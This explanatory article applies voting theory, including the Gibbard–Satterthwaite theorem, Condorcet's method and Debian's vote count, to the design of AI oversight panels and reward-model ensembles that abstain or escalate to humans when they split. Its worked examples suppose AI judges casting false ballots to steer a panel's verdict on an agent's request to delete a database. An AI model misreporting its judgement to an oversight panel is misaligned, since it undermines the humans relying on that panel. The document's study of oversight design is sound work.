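# "No winner" outcomes as a default when AI reward models or oversight panels deadlock

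## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A vote has a null outcome when it ends without choosing any of the options on the ballot. This can happen in an election, a committee, or a panel of AI models that checks another model's actions before it takes them. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers and has five other models judge each risky step in advance. The agent asks to delete a database that seems unused. Three judges vote to allow the deletion and two vote to block it.

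Under simple majority rule the deletion goes ahead, because three is more than half of five. Under a more cautious design, the panel would return no verdict (an abstention) and send the case to a human or some higher body (an escalation). Developers could do the same with reward models, which score AI outputs to steer the training of other models. When several reward models disagree about which of two responses is better, the developer would discard their scores for that pair and ask a person.

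Handing a case to a person when the panel deadlocks can prevent mistakes that are hard to undo, such as deleting the wrong database, because the person can find out who owns it. But people are slow and expensive, and if the panel splits on a third of its cases, someone has to handle all of those.

Another, more unusual argument comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result in voting theory about voters who gain by misreporting their preferences. On one reading, it shows that no voting rule can find agreement where the voters have none, so a vote should be able to end without a result. If that is right, abstaining on a split might be the honest thing for an AI panel to do, even when abstaining has drawbacks. Whether the theorem supports this argument depends on its exact terms.

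### Panels, thresholds and reward models

An oversight panel is a group of AI models, humans or both that votes on whether an AI output or action is acceptable. Whether a 3–2 vote leaves such a panel without an answer depends entirely on the rule for counting. Here are three rules that a five-judge panel might use:

| Allow–block votes | Simple majority | Four votes to allow, otherwise block | Four votes either way, otherwise no verdict |
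|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 or 4–1 | allow | allow | allow |
| 3–2 | allow | block | no verdict |
| 2–3 | block | block | no verdict |
| 1–4 or 0–5 | block | block | block |

Simple majority always gives an answer when there are two options and an odd number of judges who all vote. The middle rule, a supermajority rule, requires more than a bare majority and also always gives an answer. So a company that worries about narrow votes can block in those cases without needing a null outcome. The proposal to abstain is the rule in the right-hand column, and the share of cases that end in "no verdict" is the panel's null rate.

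Reward models need more explanation, because there is already a kind of vote inside each one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual recipe. Human annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a model that gives each response *y* a score *r(y)*, chosen so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. The most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

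P(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r(y)* − *r(y′)*))).

Equal scores predict that choices will split evenly between two responses. A gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of choices will favour the higher-scored response, and a gap of 3 predicts about 95%. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

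A reward model of this kind always returns a number, however much the annotators disagreed. Halpern and colleagues describe an idealised case in which the developer knows, for every pair of responses, the true share of people who prefer each one, and can give every response its own score. In that case, the fitted scores rank the responses exactly as the Borda count would. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another, so it tends to favour broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. They add that in practice many developers first reduce the annotators' choices to a majority label and discard the size of the split as noise.

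Aggregation happens once when the developer fits a reward model to many people's choices, and again if the developer combines the scores of several reward models. The proposal to abstain concerns the second step, but reward models that agree with each other may still have been fitted to annotators who disagreed.

### Cycles and strategic votes

With three or more options, majority voting can fail to settle a question even when the number of judges is odd. The usual standard for a clear winner is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, but sometimes no option does. Suppose three judges rank the agent's three options for the database: delete it, archive it or keep it running.

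| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | delete | archive | keep |
| Judge 2 | archive | keep | delete |
| Judge 3 | keep | delete | archive |

(Judge 3 might rank archiving last because it means paying to store data that nobody can readily use.) Judges 1 and 3 rank deleting above archiving, Judges 1 and 2 rank archiving above keeping, and Judges 2 and 3 rank keeping above deleting, each by a 2–1 majority. These majorities form a cycle, so whatever the panel chooses, two of the three judges would prefer the same alternative.

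Many voting rules still return a winner from a cycle, but the winner can depend on the rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, puts B first. Because respectable rules can disagree like this on the same ballots, somebody might prefer to report that there is no winner.

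A cycle also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the panel's rule selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one and selects "delete" in the three judges' cycle above. Judge 2 ranks archiving first, keeping second and deleting last. If Judge 2 instead reports keeping first, archiving second and deleting last, then keeping beats archiving 2–1 and still beats deleting 2–1. Keeping becomes the Condorcet winner, so Judge 2 gets a second choice instead of a last choice. Had the rule selected another option in the cycle, a different judge could have gained in the same way. A Macmillan textbook uses this argument to show that any rule for three candidates can be manipulated if it always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists and also returns a single winner from the cycle.

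A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by lying on their ballot. A rule fails this test if there is even one possible set of ballots where a lie would help the voter who tells it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no voting procedure is free of strategic voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved the conjecture for every significant procedure that does not involve chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

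Some voting rules pick exactly one winner, without using chance, for every possible set of rankings that a fixed group of voters could submit. If at least three options can win under such a rule, the rule is either dictatorial or manipulable.

A voting rule is "dictatorial" if there is one voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the others submit. A rule is "manipulable" if, for at least one set of rankings, some voter can get an outcome they truly prefer by submitting a false ranking. A rule that is not manipulable is "strategy-proof".

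The theorem depends on each of its conditions. If only two outcomes are possible, simple majority is strategy-proof and has no dictator, so the theorem does not apply to the 3–2 vote on the database unless "no verdict" counts as a third outcome. If chance is allowed, a rule that picks one voter at random and follows that ballot is strategy-proof, though few people would want to use it to manage a server. The theorem also requires that voters may submit any ranking. If all the judges placed the options on a single scale from cautious to bold, and each preferred options nearer to a favourite point on it, choosing the median judge's favourite would be strategy-proof. Judge 3's ranking does not fit this pattern if "archive" lies between "keep" and "delete" on the scale.

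Gibbard derived the result from a broader one about game forms, his term for any scheme in which the outcome depends on what individuals do. The broader result therefore still applies when scores replace rankings, as they would in a panel of reward models.

The theorem also does not establish how often manipulation happens. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of university slides on the paper, notes that a manipulable rule is one that offers no guarantee against manipulation, and that voters will often be too ignorant or too honest to exploit it. Vlek also points out that manipulation is defined only relative to a voter's honest preferences. This is simple enough for a person with a favourite candidate, but it is less clear what an AI judge's honest ranking is, or whether the judge has any stake in the outcome. Anyone who applies the theorem to AI panels needs some answer to these questions.

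The remaining requirement is that the rule always choose exactly one winner. Specialists call such a rule "resolute", and *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a handbook chapter, includes the term in its statement of the theorem. A rule that sometimes returns a null outcome is not resolute, so the theorem as stated there does not cover it.

### Where the "modern interpretation" comes from

The Wikipedia article on the theorem has a short paragraph that presents a null outcome as the right response to disagreement. It contrasts an "old" interpretation, that the theorem proves democracy is impossible, with a "modern" one, that it is pointless to hold a vote in search of agreement among people who have none. The paragraph recommends a "none of above" choice in every vote, citing the procedure of the Debian project, which makes a free operating system, as an example. It also recommends accepting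 the lack of a result as a sign that the matter needs more deliberation.

The paragraph has no citation, and neither does the historical claim that either interpretation is old or modern. The article has a notice at the top, dated June 2024, that it needs an expert in game theory because it describes the theorem and its practical importance inadequately.

An uncited paragraph may still report something that scholars believe, but Gibbard's abstract presents the theorem as a confirmed conjecture about strategic voting and contains no advice about how votes should end. His definitions leave no obvious room for such advice either. In Vlek's account of them, a voting scheme assigns one of the alternatives to every possible combination of rankings. Satterthwaite's voting procedure is similar. Eichinger (2009), in a companion set of slides titled *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, defines it as a function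 that selects an elected alternative for every set of ballots. The slides' discussion points concern the proof and its link to Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about group rankings. In both frameworks, a null outcome is either impossible or counts as one of the alternatives.

Later writers come closer. The Macmillan textbook introduces the theorem through Condorcet's method, which has several attractive properties but sometimes produces no winner. It then says that any attempt to find a system that keeps those properties and always produces a winner is "doomed". A reader could easily conclude that the demand for a winner causes the trouble, but the textbook does not draw that conclusion. It introduces the elections without a winner with the word "Unfortunately", so it seems to treat them as a defect.

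In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, lecture slides from a course on computational social choice, Endriss (2023) criticizes the theorem for applying only to resolute rules. No natural voting rule is resolute until someone adds a way of breaking ties. But a tie among several winners is different from having no winner, and this criticism of the theorem's scope is not a recommendation that votes end without a winner.

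Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, provide the most direct test of the idea, and their result counts against it. They agree that the original theorem does not show manipulation to be unavoidable, because it rules out ties, but they prove a version that permits almost unlimited ties and find that voting can still be manipulated. One of their examples looks a good deal like escalation. In the US presidential election of 1824, no candidate won a majority of the electoral vote, so the House of Representatives chose the president, and Duggan and Schwartz observe that the result surprised some voters more than others. Their theorem allows voters to have quite different expectations of what a later body will decide.

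The "modern interpretation" has no visible source in the papers that proved the theorem, and the most closely related scholarly work either makes a weaker claim or tends to contradict it. That is a reason not to cite it as the field's settled view. It could still be a good argument, but it has to be judged on its merits.

### Deadlock, rejection and low confidence

The Wikipedia paragraph conflates two ways a vote can end without a winner, and AI panels add a third.

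A deadlock occurs when the options tie or form a cycle, or when none reaches the required majority. The three judges and their database are in deadlock, and so is the five-judge panel that splits 3–2 when a decision either way requires four votes. The judges may all have firm views, but the counting rule cannot turn them into a choice.

In a rejection, the voters prefer the default option to every proposal. The default option is a ballot entry, such as Debian's "None of the above", that wins if no other option is acceptable to enough voters. Suppose the agent offers three plans for the database and all five judges rank "none of these" first. The panel has unanimously rejected all three plans, so there is no deadlock, and sending the case to a human to break one would waste that person's time.

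The paragraph recommends a "none of above" entry, which is a device for registering rejection, as the remedy for a lack of agreement, which is deadlock. Adding the entry need not help with the second problem. Voters can be divided over the default option just as they can over anything else, and a ballot with one more entry has one more place for a cycle to form. (What Debian does about ties is a separate part of its procedure.)

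Low confidence is different again, because it concerns how sure each judge is rather than how the votes fall. Suppose each of five judges reports a probability that the deletion is safe, and votes to allow it if that probability is above one half. A panel reporting 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 votes 3–2 to allow the deletion, and so does a panel reporting 0.55, 0.52, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.47. In the first panel, the judges firmly disagree, and someone should find out what the two dissenters have noticed. In the second, every judge is nearly undecided. If all five judges report 0.55, the vote is 5–0 to allow, so there is no split to trigger an escalation, even though every judge thinks there is a 45% chance that the deletion is unsafe.

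Each of these cases needs a different response from the human who receives it. If the judges are unsure of a fact, the human needs information, such as who last used the database. If the judges agree on the facts but differ over how much risk is tolerable, more information may not settle the disagreement, and the human needs the authority to decide. After a rejection, the agent needs a better plan or an instruction to leave the database alone.

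Votes alone are often not enough to distinguish a deadlock caused by conflicting preferences from one caused by indifference. Halpern and colleagues criticise the common practice of treating annotators' conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared standard, because annotators may want different things on contested subjects. Suppose annotators compare a blunt response and a gentle response to the same prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to that pair gives the two responses equal scores whether half the annotators firmly want bluntness and half firmly want gentleness, or none of them cares and they all choose at random.

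## How Debian's vote count produces "none of the above", and what it does with ties

Debian is the only example the Wikipedia paragraph gives, and its ballots include "None of the above". About a thousand volunteer developers build the operating system and settle their larger disputes through a general resolution, a ranked vote open to all of them. A Technical Committee of up to eight members rules on technical disputes. Both bodies count votes the same way, and the method poorly fits what the paragraph recommends. It can end with no proposal chosen when voters dislike all the proposals, but it always picks one when they disagree about which acceptable proposal is best.

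### The count, step by step

Voters rank the proposals and the default option together, and may rank several equally. A note in the project's constitution, whose current version Debian (2022) ratified in March of that year, explains that voters find the options they rank above the default acceptable and the options below it unacceptable. Section A.5 then sets out the count. If V(A, B) is the number of voters who prefer A to B, and D is the default option, the steps are:

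1. Drop every proposal that fewer than R voters rank above the default. R is the quorum. For a general resolution it is one and a half times the square root of the number of developers, and for the Technical Committee it is two.
2. Drop every proposal A that does not beat the default by its required ratio N. To stay in, A needs V(A, D) ≥ N × V(D, A) and also V(A, D) > V(D, A). For most proposals N is 1. It is 3 for a change to the constitution, and also when the committee overrules a developer.
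3. Compare the remaining options in pairs, including the default. A defeats B if V(A, B) > V(B, A).
4. Find the Schwartz set. An option can defeat another directly or through a chain (A defeats B, B defeats C). An option belongs to the set if it defeats, directly or through a chain, everything that defeats it in either way.
5. If options inside the set defeat each other, delete the weakest of those defeats, meaning the one with the fewest votes on the winning side, and return to step 4. If two defeats have equally many winning votes, the one with more votes against it is weaker.
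6. If one option is left in the set, it wins. If several are left, the person with the casting vote chooses among them. That person is the elected project leader in a general resolution and the chair in the committee.

A Condorcet winner among the remaining options is always alone in the Schwartz set, so the count skips step 5. The later steps handle cycles and ties.

In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10 and C beats A by 15 to 8. If all the voters rank the default last and they meet the quorum, all three proposals are in the Schwartz set, because each defeats the other two directly or through a chain. The count deletes the weakest defeat, which is A's over B, with 12 votes. B then wins because nothing defeats it, while B still defeats C and C still defeats A.

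The three judges' disagreement about the database is harder to resolve, because every majority in their cycle is 2–1. The three defeats are equally weak, so the count discards them all at once, leaving deleting, archiving and keeping the database undefeated. If the judges were Debian's Technical Committee, the chair would then choose among those three options.

The default wins only if steps 1 and 2 remove every proposal. Any proposal that gets past step 2 has beaten the default, so the default has lost to every proposal still in the count and is outside the Schwartz set. Step 5 cannot bring it into the set, because that step only deletes defeats between members.

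This usually means rejection, but a proposal can also fail without a majority against it. In Debian's tally of a 2006 vote on firmware, one proposal led the default by 199 to 111 but was dropped because it needed a ratio of 3:1. Another proposal won that vote, but if the first had been alone on the ballot, the default would have won even though most voters preferred the proposal. The default can also win if turnout is too low for a proposal to meet the quorum, or if a proposal exactly ties with the default. If the committee splits 4–4 between a single proposal and "None of the above", step 2 drops the proposal and the chair has nothing left to choose between. This deadlock ends in a null outcome, but it is over whether to accept one proposal.

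An AI panel that judges one action at a time would have this kind of ballot, with "allow" as the only proposal. With five judges and a required ratio of 3:1, Debian's count gives the same results as the earlier rule that blocks an action unless four judges allow it. The default wins whenever "allow" falls short of the ratio, even if most judges preferred "allow".

### The August 2026 vote on language models

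In August 2026 the developers voted on whether people may use large language models (LLMs) when they contribute to Debian. Debian's *General Resolution: LLM usage in Debian* (2026) lists eight proposals, ranging from a ban written into the project's Social Contract to a policy that neither endorses nor prohibits the tools. With 1,045 developers, the quorum was about 48.5. The tally that Debian (2026) published covers 425 votes:

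| Proposal | Prefer it to the default | Prefer the default | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Ban LLM contributions via the Social Contract | 144 | 257 | dropped |
| B. Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | 267 | 139 | lost 148–203 |
| C. Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176 | 230 | dropped |
| D. Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | 259 | 146 | lost 115–232 |
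| E. Responsible use of generative AI | 281 | 126 | won |
| F. A cautious approach to generative AI | 276 | 133 | lost 130–210 |
| G. Debian is created by humans | 213 | 192 | lost 139–251 |
| H. Avoid LLMs because of climate destruction | 225 | 176 | lost 154–244 |

All eight proposals met the quorum. Step 2 eliminated proposals A and C because neither had a simple majority over the default. A needed a 3:1 majority because it would have changed the Social Contract. Proposal E beat each of the other five remaining proposals head to head, so it was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle to break.

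Only 58% of the voters who ranked E and B differently preferred E. If Debian had required a two-thirds majority between proposals, as a cautious designer might for an AI panel, no proposal would have won. Under the actual rule, E could win with a narrower lead because a majority had already found it acceptable.

In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, the developer Hertzog (2026) published a ranking that shows how a voter can use the default to mark that limit. Hertzog ranked B and D first, then F and H, then E, then "None of the above", and last the three proposals that would forbid LLM use in various ways. Hertzog thought E, the eventual winner, was basically the status quo and failed to acknowledge the concerns about AI, but still ranked it above the default.

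Other voters must have accepted proposals that contradict each other. Proposal G would have disallowed AI output in direct contributions, and 213 voters preferred it to the default. Since 281 of the 425 voters preferred E to the default, at least 69 people ranked both G and E above it. Perhaps they wanted the project to have some policy, whichever it was, but the totals cannot show this.

The project had tried to take up the same question six months earlier. In February, Nussbaum circulated a draft resolution in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* to find out where the developers stood. A reply, *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), argued against voting yet because a general resolution is for when a decision is ready to be made, and an early vote would be extremely divisive. According to LWN's *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*, the debate mostly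 subsided without anyone putting a resolution forward.

Debian went without an answer for a while because people decided it was too early to settle the question and stopped pressing it, not because of a vote. Nussbaum later proposed B and seconded E. The February draft never reached a ballot, so it is hard to know whether the delay made the August result clearer.

### What happened when the committee tied

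The Technical Committee tied twice in 2014, both times over init systems. An init system is the first program to start when a computer boots, and it launches the others. The committee had to choose the default for the next Debian release on Linux, and the leading candidates were systemd and upstart. Corbet (2014) reported in *The Debian technical committee vote concludes* that they tied with four votes each. The chair, Bdale Garbee, used the casting vote for systemd.

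The committee then voted on whether software may require a specific init system. That vote also tied, between options L and N. Garbee gave the casting vote to N, under which the committee chose "to not pass a resolution at the current time" (quoted in *Second Debian init System Vote Concludes*).

This is about as close as Debian has come to resolving a deadlock with a null outcome, but the count did not produce that outcome automatically. Option N was a proposal with its own text and supporters. The chair, who had the authority to break the tie and had already voted for N, chose it. A different chair could have chosen a policy from the same tied ballots.

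The wider membership voted on the coupling question that November. Of the four proposals, one declared that a general resolution was not required. The default was then called "Further Discussion", and it lost to all four, as the tally from Debian (2014) shows:

| Proposal | Prefer it to the default | Prefer the default |
|---|---|---|
| Packages may not, in general, require a specific init system | 241 | 212 |
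| Support for other init systems is recommended but not mandatory | 366 | 99 |
| Packages may require specific init systems if maintainers decide | 286 | 166 |
| A general resolution is not required | 358 | 95 |

The fourth proposal won, beating its nearest rival by 280 to 180. By choosing it, the developers declined to make a rule. Most of the voters who wanted the project to leave the matter alone did not want to keep discussing it, so this vote was not a win for the default. A panel could make the same distinction by listing "no ruling is needed" separately from "none of these".

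Even so, the question came back. The project held another general resolution on init systems after its 2019 leadership election.

### How often the default has won

Debian's official index of decided votes had 65 entries by September 2026, and 28 of them were elections for project leader. In the other 37 votes, the default won at least three times. Two of those wins were in October 2006. In one, the default, "Further Discussion", beat a proposal to recall the project leader by 277 votes to 48 (Debian, 2006). In the other, the default won by 149 to 136 against a statement about which works must come with source code (Debian, *General Resolution: Position statement clarifying DFSG #2*, 2006). The third win was in August 2016, when the default beat a proposal about a private mailing list by 134 to 118 (Debian, *General Resolution: Declassifying debian-private*, 2016).

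All three ballots had only one proposal, so developers were not deadlocked between several acceptable plans. They were effectively answering a yes-or-no question, and they voted no. In Debian's *Results for General Resolution: Recall the project leader* (2006), the project secretary announced that the motion to recall the leader had "failed". Given the margin, few people can have taken "Further Discussion" literally.

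The 2016 case is better evidence that a null outcome leads to useful deliberation. Developers hold confidential discussions on a mailing list called debian-private. In 2005 they voted to make its archives public under certain conditions, but nobody carried this out. The 2016 proposal would have repealed that resolution and let the list's managers release excerpts of historical interest, after giving developers "sufficient time and opportunity" to object. The secretary, Roeckx (2016), announced the result as "Further Discussion".

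Further discussion followed. Wolf (2016), a developer, noted that several people had found the phrase about time and opportunity too vague, and proposed a plain repeal of the 2005 resolution. Other developers added two alternatives. The second vote closed in October, nine weeks after the first, and all three proposals comfortably beat the default, according to Debian's page for the second vote (2016). The winner, "Remain private", forbade any release without the consent of the people who wrote the messages. It beat the default by 186 to 44 and the plain repeal by 130 to 83.

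In *On the results of vote "gr_private2"*, Wolf expressed surprise at the result, having expected "Further Discussion" to land somewhere among the three proposals. Wolf thought the first vote had failed because many people believed the privacy of their messages was at risk. That explanation fits the second result well, but it could not have been inferred from the first count alone, since 134 to 118 shows only that the proposal was unpopular. People worked out the reasons on the mailing list and rewrote the ballot.

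When a general resolution ends in the default option, the process is over, and another vote happens only if someone drafts a proposal and finds enough sponsors. Until Wolf did so, the 2005 resolution stayed in force but unimplemented. In leadership elections, however, the constitution requires the project to repeat the election if "None Of The Above" wins, "many times if necessary", presumably because the project cannot do without a leader for long.

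### Why "Further Discussion" became "None of the above"

The old name could affect how people voted. In March 2006 the developers voted on the GNU Free Documentation License, a licence for manuals that lets authors include sections nobody else may change. Debian (2006) lists four options: works under this licence are never suitable for Debian's main collection, they are free if they have no unmodifiable sections, they are compatible with Debian's guidelines in general, or "Further discussion". The second option won.

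Afterwards a participant on the voting list searched the ballots and found 67 that ranked the first option first and the second option second, 59 that reversed that order, and 5 that tied the two for first. To the participant, this looked like voting for a resolution "no matter what it says" when the two sides should have been seeking a compromise. Supporters of each position could have marked the rival position as unacceptable by ranking the default second.

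Landry (2006) replied that the voters probably just wanted the emails about the licence to stop. As evidence, Landry quoted Anthony Towns, who had written that one amendment had been discussed so much that it ought to rank above "Further Discussion". Landry called this voter fatigue and considered it a flaw in the voting method.

We can't tell from the ballots who was right. The second option was a middle position between the first and the third, so a voter could sincerely prefer one of the first two and accept the other. But Towns's remark does show the problem with the name "Further Discussion". Someone who ranked a proposal above that option might find the proposal acceptable, or might merely be tired of the argument and so help a bad proposal pass step 2.

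In late 2021 the developer Russ Allbery proposed replacing the default option, "Further Discussion", with "None of the above". The rationale in Debian's *General Resolution: Change the resolution process* (2021) argued that "Further Discussion" had implications beyond rejecting the other options, which might discourage developers from ranking it above proposals they wished to reject. "None of the above" would mean only rejection.

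Allbery's proposal also limited how long discussion could last before a vote. The old rules gave the original proposer special control over when voting began, so that person could cut off discussion while others were still preparing alternatives. Under the new rules, discussion lasts two to three weeks, though the project leader can move either limit by up to a week. Adding or amending an option resets the deadline to one week after the change, within those limits. In 2026 the debate on LLMs lasted the full three weeks, from 23 July to 13 August.

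Wouter Verhelst proposed a rival version with the same new default but no fixed limit on discussion. Discussion would start at one week, and developers could sponsor extensions that became steadily harder to obtain. Verhelst argued that controversial votes are the most likely to need extra time, and that their proposers are the least likely to agree to withdraw everything and start again. Allbery's version beat Verhelst's by 107 to 82 in the January 2022 vote, although Verhelst's did slightly better against the default, at 188 to 17 compared with 180 to 24. Both versions had passed step 2, so their margins over the default did not affect the result.

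None of this fits the Wikipedia paragraph's advice to treat a null outcome as a call for more deliberation. Debian deliberately renamed its default option to remove that message, and the same amendment limited deliberation before a vote. Developers can still start again after a rejection, as they did in 2016.

The amendment also fixed the rules for electing the Technical Committee's chair. That election has no default option, and the old text didn't define the outcome of a tie, which the rationale called "a technical flaw". The constitution now has the secretary arrange a random choice among the tied candidates.

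### A committee that has to decide

Allbery at first wanted to keep "Further discussion" as the default for the Technical Committee. When another developer suggested using the same default everywhere, Allbery (2021) explained in *Re: GR: Change the resolution process* that if someone has asked the committee for a decision, "None of the above" does not end the process. The committee still has the issue before it and "has to keep discussing it". Allbery did not feel strongly about the name, and the revised proposal of 25 November 2021 gave the committee "None of the above" as well.

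The point still holds under the new name, and it applies to AI oversight panels more directly than anything in the rules for general resolutions. Debian's members can decline to issue a statement about LLMs without holding up their work. A panel that has to rule on an agent's request to delete a database is more like the committee. If the panel reaches no decision, the agent is still waiting, and someone has to decide whether to treat the lack of a ruling as "no", "ask again" or "ask a human".

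The committee also shows how much can depend on the exact wording of a threshold. It needs a 3:1 majority to overrule a developer. Before December 2015, the constitution required a proposal to beat the default by strictly more than its ratio. A September 2006 tally by Debian (2006) shows the old test: a constitutional amendment passed because 242 to 23, or about 10.5, was greater than 3. The 2015 amendment changed "more than" to "at least". (The separate requirement that more voters prefer the proposal than the default is still strict, which is why a 4–4 tie fails.) For a committee of eight in which everyone takes a side, the results are:

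| For–against | Ratio | More than 3:1 | At least 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–1 | 7 | passes | passes |
| 6–2 | 3 | fails | passes |
| 5–3 | 1.67 | fails | fails |

Under the old wording, two of the eight members could block the other six, whereas the new wording requires three. The difference is greater on a committee of four, where a 3–1 vote is exactly 3:1, so the old wording let any one member veto a decision. The two versions differ only when the number of votes is a multiple of four, so a designer who tested a panel of five or seven judges would not notice the difference.

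For a panel that votes thousands of times a day, this small difference could leave many harmless actions unapproved. Suppose each of eight AI judges independently approves a harmless action 90% of the time. The panel would fail to approve about 19% of harmless actions if approval required more than 3:1, and about 4% if it required at least 3:1. Real judges' errors are unlikely to be independent, so the actual figures would differ.

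## The case for no result as the honest answer to disagreement

Debian's rules and the papers that proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give little support to the idea that a vote should end without a result when voters disagree. Better arguments for it come from other parts of voting theory and from models of juries. There is also some evidence that disagreement among AI models can help a developer find faults in written rules.

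### Condorcet's method without a forced winner

Condorcet's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise returns no winner. In this form, no voter can use a false ballot to replace the winner with an option they like better.

Suppose *x* wins when everyone votes honestly, but one voter prefers *y*. Since *x* won, more voters rank *x* above *y* than the reverse. That voter already ranks *y* above *x*, so changing the ballot cannot add a vote to *y*'s side. This means *x* still beats *y*, so *y* cannot be the Condorcet winner. The same proof applies to any group of voters who all prefer *y* to *x*.

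The Borda count lacks this protection. Suppose the agent adds a fourth option for the database, moving it to a cheaper server, and three judges award points by rank:

| | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | archive | delete | keep | move |
| Judge 3, honest ballot | delete | archive | keep | move |
| Judge 3, false ballot | delete | keep | move | archive |

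If Judge 3 is honest, archiving beats deleting by 8 points to 7, but if Judge 3 falsely ranks archiving last, deleting wins by 7 to 6. Under Condorcet's method, archiving wins either way because Judges 1 and 2 both rank it first.

The proof covers only changes from one winner to another. A voter might still gain by turning a winner into a null outcome or the reverse, depending on how the voter feels about null outcomes.

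Forcing a winner out of a cycle removes the protection. In the three judges' cycle over the database, Judge 2 could overturn a win for deleting by falsely ranking keeping first. Macmillan's textbook leaves the other two possible winners as an exercise, but the same trick works for them:

| Rule selects | Judge who ranks it last | Honest ballot | False ballot | New Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
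| delete | Judge 2 | archive, keep, delete | keep, archive, delete | keep |
| archive | Judge 3 | keep, delete, archive | delete, keep, archive | delete |
| keep | Judge 1 | delete, archive, keep | archive, delete, keep | archive |

If the rule returns nothing from the cycle, there is no winner for these false ballots to replace.

The textbook states the full theorem as a list of incompatible properties, including always producing a winner, never having ties and satisfying the Pareto condition (an option cannot win if everyone prefers some other option). Condorcet's method gives up only the guarantee of a winner, as long as "manipulation" means trading one winner for another. Someone who values the other properties more could reasonably choose to drop this guarantee.

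There is also a fairness argument, which applies even if nobody lies. Lederer (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory*, points out that when voters split evenly between two options, there is no fair way to pick a single winner without using chance. The three judges' cycle has the same problem. Replacing "delete" with "archive", "archive" with "keep" and "keep" with "delete" on every ballot turns Judge 1's ballot into Judge 2's, Judge 2's into Judge 3's, and Judge 3's into Judge 1's, so the panel has the same three ballots as before. A rule that ignores both who cast each ballot and what the options are called therefore has no basis for choosing one option over the others.

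This is a good reason to report a perfectly symmetrical cycle as a deadlock. It does not apply to a 3–2 vote, where one side has more votes. It is also weaker when the options differ in kind. For example, a panel might reasonably favour keeping a database over deleting it because deletion is hard to undo.

A lottery would be fair too. Lederer discusses a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks at random from all the options. Under this rule, for any false ballot, there is some way of valuing the options that fits the voter's ranking and leaves the voter no better off for lying. This protection is weak, and Lederer also proves that with at least four options and ten voters, if all voters value their first choices equally, their second choices equally and so on, someone can manipulate any lottery rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one.

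### Returning a shortlist

When a panel's majority preferences form a cycle, it could return the options still in contention and let a human choose, much as the chair does when Debian's Technical Committee ties. Whether voters can manipulate this rule depends on how they compare one shortlist with another.

Kelly proposed a cautious test in 1977. If voters know nothing about how someone will pick from a shortlist, they can be sure of preferring shortlist X to shortlist Y only if every option in X is at least as good, in their view, as every option in Y. A rule passes the test if no voter can use a false ballot to get a shortlist that they would prefer in this sense. For voters who never rank two options equally, Lederer gives these results:

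| Rule | Shortlist | Passes Kelly's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | the options with the most first places | no |
| Borda | the options with the most points | no |
| Copeland | the options with the best head-to-head record | no |
| Top cycle | the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it | yes |
| Omninomination | every option that some voter ranks first | yes |
| Pareto | every option except those that all voters rank below some other option | yes |

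The three judges' preferences form a cycle, so the top cycle contains all three options. Judge 2 likes archiving best, then keeping, then deleting. If Judge 2 falsely ranks keeping first, the shortlist shrinks to keeping alone. This rules out Judge 2's last choice but also the first, so it is not a clear gain by Kelly's test.

When no head-to-head votes tie, the top cycle is the same as the Schwartz set in step 4 of Debian's count. Debian then breaks the cycle to get a single winner, but a panel could stop there and escalate.

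The top cycle also passes a stricter test, named after Fishburn, which assumes that a chairperson will choose from the shortlist by their own ranking, which the voters don't know. Brandt and Lederer proved that, among rules that depend only on head-to-head margins and meet two further technical conditions, only the top cycle passes this test. If AI judges know that a human will make the final choice but can't predict what the human wants, this result is an argument for giving the human the whole cycle.

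The shortlist can include some poor options, however, because the top cycle fails the Pareto condition, as Lederer points out. Suppose the three judges also consider moving the database to a cheaper server, and each of them ranks this just below archiving:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | delete | archive | move | keep |
| Judge 2 | archive | move | keep | delete |
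| Judge 3 | keep | delete | archive | move |

Moving the database beats keeping it, keeping beats deleting, deleting beats archiving, and archiving beats moving, so the top cycle contains all four options. It includes moving the database even though every judge would rather archive it.

Tied rankings are a bigger problem for AI panels. A judge that scores options out of ten will often give two of them the same score. When ballots can contain ties, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner fails even Kelly's test. The omninomination and Pareto rules still pass, but Lederer notes that they tend to leave many options on the shortlist.

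Kelly's test also assumes that voters cannot compare most shortlists, but in practice they may have some idea of what will happen next. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem covers optimists, who judge a shortlist by its best option, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. It applies when there are at least three options, the rule treats all voters alike and every option can win. Under these conditions, an optimist or a pessimist can sometimes gain from a false ballot, unless the shortlist always includes every voter's first choice.

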